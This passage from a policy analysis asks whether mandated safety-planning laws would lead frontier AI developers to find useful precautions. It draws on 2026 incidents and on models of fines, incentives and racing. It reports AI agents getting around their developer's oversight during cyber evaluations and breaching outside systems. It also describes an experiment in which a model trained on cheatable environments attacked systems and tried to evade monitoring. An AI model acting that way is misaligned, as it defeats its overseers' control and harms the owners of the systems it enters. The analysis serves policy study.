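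| **OpenAI staff did not pass on warnings** | Rules on whom to tell and who can stop a test | Staff time and some false alarms | Probably, by rehearsing an incident |
| **ExploitGym included tasks that may be impossible** | Check the tasks and let models stop safely | Low to moderate | Yes, because the test's creators had warned of this |
| **OpenAI's isolation depended on software with unknown flaws** | Several independent barriers | High, with delays to research | Not the flaws, but possibly the need for a second barrier |
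| **Anthropic's partner left internet access open** | Check the connection before each test | Low | Yes |
| **Anthropic's contractor platforms had no biology classifiers** | Correct the setting and test it | Low | Only if the plan covered those platforms |
| **Anthropic's training environments contained faults** | Stop changes, then review and repair | High, including a month's freeze | Yes, but Anthropic began the review itself |

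The most useful step would have been an inventory like the one that begins a TURA plan. A developer could list every place where its models run, including customer products, internal coding, training, its own and its partners' evaluations, and contractors' platforms, and then record which safeguards are active in each. Three of the lapses in the table would have shown up as blanks on that list.

These judgements benefit from hindsight, because after an accident it is easy to see which check would have prevented it. Beforehand, that check would have been one of hundreds, and most of the others would have cost money without preventing anything. Judging planning only by the checks that would have prevented accidents therefore overstates its value, as would judging TURA only by the factories that found large savings.

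The faulty training environments are the best candidate for a saving that developers might overlook, because they waste compute as well as making models less safe. Anthropic has since strengthened the evidence for the link to safety by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other systems and tried to get around monitoring, while versions of Anthropic's models without this training did not misbehave to the same degree. The faults were far more concentrated than in ordinary training, so the experiment shows what faulty environments can do but not how much harm they usually cause. Anthropic also did its review without waiting for a regulator, so its own repairs fail the third condition, but a developer that has never done such a review could still make this discovery.

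### What the existing plans missed

OpenAI and Anthropic already had written frameworks when these incidents occurred, and California's law had been in force since January. The law requires large developers to describe, among other things, how they approach the risk that a model in internal use will get around the company's oversight. OpenAI's agents did this in July. OpenAI also had an incident response plan and a committee of safety leaders that judges whether its safeguards are adequate.

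The developers had also been warned about this general type of risk. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had concluded by June that agents inside the major developers plausibly had both the ability and the motive to run on their own without people knowing. But the developers had not turned that warning into checks on particular tests.

The way the lapses came to light is also discouraging for supporters of planning, because none is known to have been discovered by writing a framework. Most were discovered through accidents or outsiders. A security alert led OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, and preparations for METR's review uncovered the fourth incident. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that some contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models.

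On the other hand, the gaps may reflect the way developers wrote their plans. A framework that focuses on dangerous capabilities and the decision to release a model can easily leave out a contractor's website. Anthropic's February report did not cover the contractor platforms. Its August report did, and in it Anthropic corrected its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. Repeated planning can correct earlier mistakes, although Anthropic had already closed the gap by the time the second report appeared.

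Outside reviewers can speed up such corrections. METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report on automated research and expected Anthropic to change the public version afterwards. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic also asked Claude to compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code. Claude took 24 minutes and found problems including a section that was more reassuring than the evidence justified. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but published the report without fully addressing them, citing a lack of time.

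Planning might also help large companies coordinate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of the company's safety goals require different departments to work together. At OpenAI, the team that saw the agents' messages and the leaders who later handled the security incident did not have the same information. A plan that assigned responsibility for reporting such messages could have closed this gap at little cost, if staff had followed it.

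### Whether developers choose safety measures efficiently

A developer could also have known about these precautions and decided that they were not worth adopting. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when developers make such choices well. In the simplest model, a developer will sacrifice a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. It would then adopt effective precautions that sacrifice little usefulness first, so a required plan would reveal few that it had missed.

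Redwood Research thinks this model fits two situations. In one, the developer cares about the same risks as safety researchers do but has to hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is close behind. In the other, the developer cares less about safety but makes concessions to people who understand the risks. For example, valued employees might threaten to resign unless the company adopts certain measures. If the company will accept a fixed total cost, the employees have reason to ask for the measures that improve safety most for that cost.

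The model does not hold when pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then chooses the measures that satisfy those people at the lowest cost, whether or not the measures do much for safety. Redwood Research thinks this situation is plausibly the more important one. It also thinks a few employees implementing cheap techniques could prevent a lot of harm, which implies that companies have not adopted all of those techniques.

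The events of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers already choose their safety measures efficiently. In its evaluations, OpenAI gave highly capable models a reason to attack computer systems and removed some of the models' usual safeguards. Monitoring would have been especially valuable in these tests, yet OpenAI monitored ordinary coding work more thoroughly. One possible reason is that outsiders can see and criticise failures in products more easily than failures in internal tests. But products also have far more users, so a developer that cared only about safety might also protect products first.

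A simpler explanation is that the companies did not notice the gaps. Anthropic and its partner both believed that their tests had no internet access, so neither had decided that checking was too expensive. Redwood Research's model describes how developers choose among measures they know of, and it does not cover a developer that is mistaken about its own systems. A required inventory could correct such a mistake. It would help less if a developer knew about the gap but preferred to spend its money on measures that outsiders would notice. Such a developer might also write its plan for those outsiders.

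### Avoided losses and savings

Most of these precautions would have spared the developer a loss but not lowered its yearly spending. A factory that installs a cheaper-to-run washing line saves money every year, whereas a developer that checks its internet connections spends a little more every year and benefits only if the checks prevent an accident.

Suppose a set of checks costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million incident from 10% to 4%. The expected loss falls by $6 million a year, so the developer is $5 million a year better off on average. But in most years, its accounts will show only the $1 million cost. If its managers think the checks would lower the chance only from 1% to 0.4%, they will value the checks at $600,000 a year and leave them out. They probably won't discover their mistake until an incident occurs.

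An avoided loss can still satisfy the condition that the firm ends up better off, but not every part of the loss counts equally. Lost training time, repairs and abandoned models are direct costs to the developer. The developer would also spend money answering subpoenas and congressional letters, but because governments put pressure on companies that harm others. Avoiding that expense resembles 3M's saving on pollution control equipment, which was real but depended on other rules. If $40 million of the invented loss came from inquiries and bad publicity, the checks would still prevent an expected $3.6 million a year of direct losses and so would pay for themselves. If the direct loss were smaller or the checks more expensive, whether they paid for themselves could depend entirely on outside pressure.

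OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough figures to make this calculation for the real incidents. Their losses also leave out the cost to the companies whose systems the agents entered, except for any compensation the developers pay.

The incidents have also made it harder to credit future discoveries to the law. Every frontier developer now has reason to check its internet connections and monitor its cyber evaluations. If these measures appear in the frameworks that New York and Illinois require, developers will probably have learned of them from the breaches rather than the planning.

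### The record that would settle the question

A developer could keep a record of every safety measure it considers, with the following details:

- when somebody first identified it, and whether that happened during required planning
- whether anyone in the company had already proposed it
- the cost of the search, including searches that found nothing
- the cost of carrying out the measure
- the yearly savings, separate from any estimate of avoided losses
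- whether the company adopted it and, if not, why

The date and origin of a measure would help show whether the company would have missed it without the plan, and its costs and savings would show whether the company ended up better off. Including rejected measures and failed searches would keep a few successes from being taken as typical of the whole exercise. It would also help to know whether other developers adopted the same measure at about the same time, since they might all have been responding to the same incident.

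METR's proposal after the Hugging Face breach would supply part of this evidence. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally through independent researchers. The log would show which precautions were missing, but it would not reveal compute-saving measures unconnected to any incident. To find those, someone would have to compare successive plans with the company's earlier internal proposals. If useful measures regularly appeared first in the plans, and their savings exceeded the full cost of searching, frontier developers would be making the kind of discovery that TURA's supporters describe.

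## What the laws must do if self-interest will not carry out the plans

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, safeguards that mainly protect outsiders usually have a negative implementation payoff, M. When M is negative, a law has to make the developer both plan honestly and carry out the plan. If regulators cannot judge the planning, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write plans that minimise their own costs instead of maximising the benefit to society. If regulators can judge only the planning, firms may write good plans but will not carry out the expensive parts.

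The frontier AI laws are more exposed to the first problem, because developers choose most of what goes into their safety frameworks.

### Duties to plan and duties to act

The model has two penalties, P1 for not planning and P2 for planning without implementing. Under the state laws, a developer risks P1 if it fails to write, publish or review its framework. New York's supervisory office, DIGIT, could raise P1 by treating a very weak framework as a failure to plan, if its powers allow it.

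A developer risks P2 if it breaks a promise in its framework. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will raise P2 by making broken promises easier to detect. Incident reports also help detect them, but only after something has gone wrong. A developer that leaves an expensive safeguard out of its framework will usually risk neither penalty.

### Whether the fines outweigh the cost of a delay

The smallest company subject to California's full duties has revenue of just over $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine of $1 million equals about 18 hours of that revenue. New York and Illinois can impose a $3 million fine for a later violation, a little over two days' revenue.

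Suppose this company's framework requires it to hold back a new model for four weeks, and the delay costs it 10% of its revenue during that time, or about $3.8 million. If it releases the model anyway and expects a 50% chance of the maximum fine, the expected penalty is $500,000 in California and $1.5 million for a repeat offender in New York. Breaking the promise is cheaper in both states. Even if a $3 million fine were certain, it would cost less than the delay.

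The gap is wider for the leading developers, because the maximum fine does not grow with their revenue. For the fines to match the $80 million cost of the delay in the earlier example, California would have to prove 80 separate violations and win the maximum fine for each.

The European fine does grow with the company. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. If a developer were certain to pay that, a four-week delay would be cheaper than the fine as long as it cost less than 39% of the developer's revenue for those weeks. If the chance of paying were one in ten, the delay would have to cost less than 4% of that revenue.

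Fines are only part of P2. A developer that breaks a published promise may also lose the trust of customers, staff and investors, and give legislators a reason to pass a stricter law. Those consequences probably matter more than a $1 million fine, but they follow only if somebody notices the broken promise.

### The incentive not to look

Larger fines would make developers keep more of their promises, but might also make them promise less and search less. Coglianese and Lazer show why by extending their example of a firm with a 10% chance of finding a change worth $1 million. They add a 10% chance that the search will uncover something that helps only the public and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it.

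| What the search finds | Chance | Result for the firm | Contribution to E(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A profitable change** | 10% | Gains $1 million | +$100,000 |
| **A change that helps only the public** | 10% | Has to spend $2 million | −$200,000 |
| **Nothing useful** | 80% | No gain or loss | $0 |
| **Total** | 100% | | −$100,000 |

Without the duty to implement, E(M) was $100,000. Now the firm would rather not plan even if planning were free. The public may lose the profitable change as well, because nobody looks for it.

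A penalty for not planning, P1, can only partly correct this. If planning costs $50,000, P1 has to exceed $150,000 before the firm will plan. But the penalty only makes the firm produce a document, so the firm can still search half-heartedly. If it finds an expensive measure that would help the public, it has a reason to hide the measure. Coglianese and Lazer therefore argue that a duty to implement works only if regulators can observe the planning. They suggest penalties for falsifying data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurement of some of the data.

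Frontier developers cannot legally avoid planning, but they choose which tests to run and how to interpret the results. If a dangerous result would delay a release under a developer's framework, the people who interpret the result know what the delay would cost the company.

### Anthropic's revision of its scaling policy

A company can drop an expensive promise when it is about to have to keep it, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows. The first version, from September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

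Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead and no competitor would soon have such a model. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor at that level could show it had contained the catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic would wait until it matched them.

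The main reason Anthropic (2026) gives is that the danger depends on all developers. If one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. It also cites a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company can build alone. For example, the research organisation RAND says that its highest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible".

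Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. This is one insider's account, from someone arguing for the change, but it describes the same incentive as Coglianese and Lazer's example, in which a firm doesn't want a finding because of what it would then have to do.

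The critics mostly accept that the old pledge was unworkable, but they object that Anthropic benefited from it for more than two years. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change openly, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and made future cooperation between developers and governments harder. In comments on Karnofsky's post, critics including Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argue that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replies that he always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

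In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they were negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They note that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs.

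### Whether a duty to follow the plan rewards vague plans

The revision weakened some of Anthropic's promises. The company used to promise that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and even then the written case is only a recommendation to the industry. Protecting model weights against theft by governments also became a recommendation. The goals in the company's new safety roadmap are public but not binding.

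Although the plan now requires less in the distant future, it is more specific about the next few months. The old policy left the safeguards for later levels largely undefined, while the roadmap sets goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development. Anthropic says it could have defined the later levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also kept its existing safeguards.

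The policy is voluntary, so no fine prompted the revision. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties. The revision therefore doesn't directly test the state laws, but it suggests how developers may respond to them. If embarrassment alone could make a developer uncomfortable with an expensive promise, the prospect of a lawsuit gives it another reason not to make one. A developer can also put its ambitious goals in a voluntary document and only modest commitments in the enforceable one.

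A company can still keep a written promise to slow down, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI slowed the development of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, as its framework required. But that delay was short and followed a serious security incident at OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a promise that required a six-month delay. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a framework like this.

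### What planning laws achieve without savings

Planning laws can be worth having even if they uncover no savings. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that the chief task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, may be to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Experts disagree about how large those risks are and when they will arise, and much of the evidence is inside the companies. On this view, a framework is useful if it shows a regulator what a developer tests for and what it does with the results.

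A written standard can also make a company do things it would otherwise neglect. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved its current resistance to jailbreaks without something like its scaling policy. The work depended on many groups, including the engineers who run the models, the staff who handle complaints about blocked requests, and the partners who sell the models on other platforms. Many of these people had other priorities, but they learned from the policy that the company's leaders wanted this done. Karnofsky is unsure whether the work was the best use of so much effort.

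Writing the results down helped too. In 2025 Anthropic prepared a report explaining why it believed its new safeguards met its own standard. Karnofsky says writing it showed the staff where the weaknesses were. Later, when someone proposed relaxing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

These benefits come from a company that wrote its policy voluntarily. A less willing developer could publish a document that tells outsiders very little. Karnofsky answers that outsiders can compare one company's reports with another's, but he concedes that the pressure this creates depends on how much people worry about AI.

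### Minimum content

The most direct remedy for weak plans is to prescribe more of their content. ARI proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for each framework in five areas, including cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control. The regulator would update the standards regularly but could not reduce the margin of safety. If one developer showed that a stronger measure was feasible, the regulator could later require it of everyone.

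That last feature could discourage discoveries. A developer that expects an expensive measure to become compulsory may prefer not to demonstrate it. But a developer that already uses the measure would like its competitors to bear the same cost.

Detailed requirements can also direct effort to the wrong place. To meet its own standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few security measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many small improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

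A regulator can reduce this risk by specifying what companies must address and letting them decide how. The US rule on chemical accidents, for example, requires written operating procedures for start-up, normal operation, emergency shutdown and several other situations, but each plant writes its own. An AI law could similarly require an inventory of where models run and which safeguards are active there. The regulator would not need to know how to close any gaps the inventory exposed.

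### Outside verification

ARI distinguishes between checking that a developer follows its framework and checking that the framework is good enough. Illinois's auditors will check only that developers follow their frameworks. Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would do both from the start, and private auditors could later take over some of the compliance checks. Developers would pay these auditors through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

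People who can judge the plans are hard to find. American meat plants have government inspectors on site, but Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report to Congress that found the inspectors often lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' safety plans. Frontier AI is harder to judge, and its developers compete with the government for the same experts. ARI suggests special hiring and pay rules. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations yet do the kind of review it wants for its risk reports. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to use them.

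### Limits on results

A regulator could also limit the harm itself, so that a company could not protect itself with a vague plan. The American meat rules combine planning with tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. The tests alone would not be enough, because inspectors can sample only some of the meat and plants sometimes have to ship it before the results arrive.

AI catastrophes are too rare to count in this way, so the regulator would have to limit the estimated risk instead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has sketched a scheme in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the group's worked example, the scheme reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Those figures are judgements, and Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that assessors could disagree widely about the same model.

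Liability does not require an estimate in advance. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and let the attorney general seek damages if they did not. The penalty would have depended on the harm and the care taken, not only on what the developer had promised. But a developer cannot pay more than it is worth, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters.

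### Public money and the rebound effect

Massachusetts made its planning mandate more effective by using fees from factories to pay for research and free advice. A government could likewise pay for better safety tests, cheaper monitoring methods or secure computing facilities that several developers could use. This would lower the planning cost and raise M, so developers would adopt more measures voluntarily. But frontier developers are rich and employ their own experts, so public money might pay for work they would have done anyway. The money would do more good if the results were open to everyone, including smaller companies.

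Developers may also use cheaper safety to go faster. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author, uses a model in which competing developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model, by Trager and four colleagues, in which a technical breakthrough in safety could leave companies' systems as risky as before.

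Suppose, with invented figures, that each major release carries a 2% risk of a serious accident. A developer accepts a total risk of about 4% a year to keep up with its competitors, so it releases two models a year. A new technique then halves the risk of each release to 1%. If the developer still accepts 4%, it will release four models a year and the public will be no safer. If it releases three, the yearly risk will fall to about 3%, and the public will get half the benefit it would get if the developer still released two.

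A full rebound is possible but not inevitable. If a shortage of chips limits the number of releases, cheaper safety will not lead to many more. The size of the rebound depends on whether the cost or danger of releasing a model was holding the developer back.

The rebound also affects which remedy to choose. A rule that requires a particular safeguard for every release does not prevent extra releases. Under a cap on total risk, a developer can still offset each safety improvement by taking more risk, up to the cap. A limit on the pace of development would let the public keep more of the safety benefit.

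### Coordination between developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a common limit of this kind. Three developers each choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable, during a period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If they keep racing but must each spend 25% of their compute on safety, instead of the assumed 5%, the chance falls only to 53.6%.

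In the model, a developer slows down until another month of delay no longer reduces the danger enough to be worth the wait. At racing speed, one more month would lower the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083. If developers raced only because of ordinary impatience and because each counts only its own third of the danger, that month would have to lower the hazard by less than 0.0075. Gan attributes the difference to the prize for finishing first.

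The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan sets the strength of the prize so that the developers choose the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no prize, however strong, would make them choose that speed. The common rule also leaves out what customers lose when better models arrive later, so 69 months is not necessarily the best pace for society.

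The more useful result is that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its competitors slow down only partly. This supports Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge. Some experimental evidence also suggests that restraint can be hard to sustain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and links unsafe choices to falling behind.

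The industry's latest joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not address this problem. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to lower risk if they lead to more safety work, but not to slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster.

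A binding limit on the speed of AI development would be hard to agree on and enforce. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity, and American law may not reach developers abroad. Requiring every developer to install the same safeguard is a more modest form of coordination. In the earlier example, all five developers gained from having to install a safeguard that none would have bought alone. Specific minimum standards in the state laws, or in a federal one, could require such a safeguard without any agreement on how fast AI should advance.
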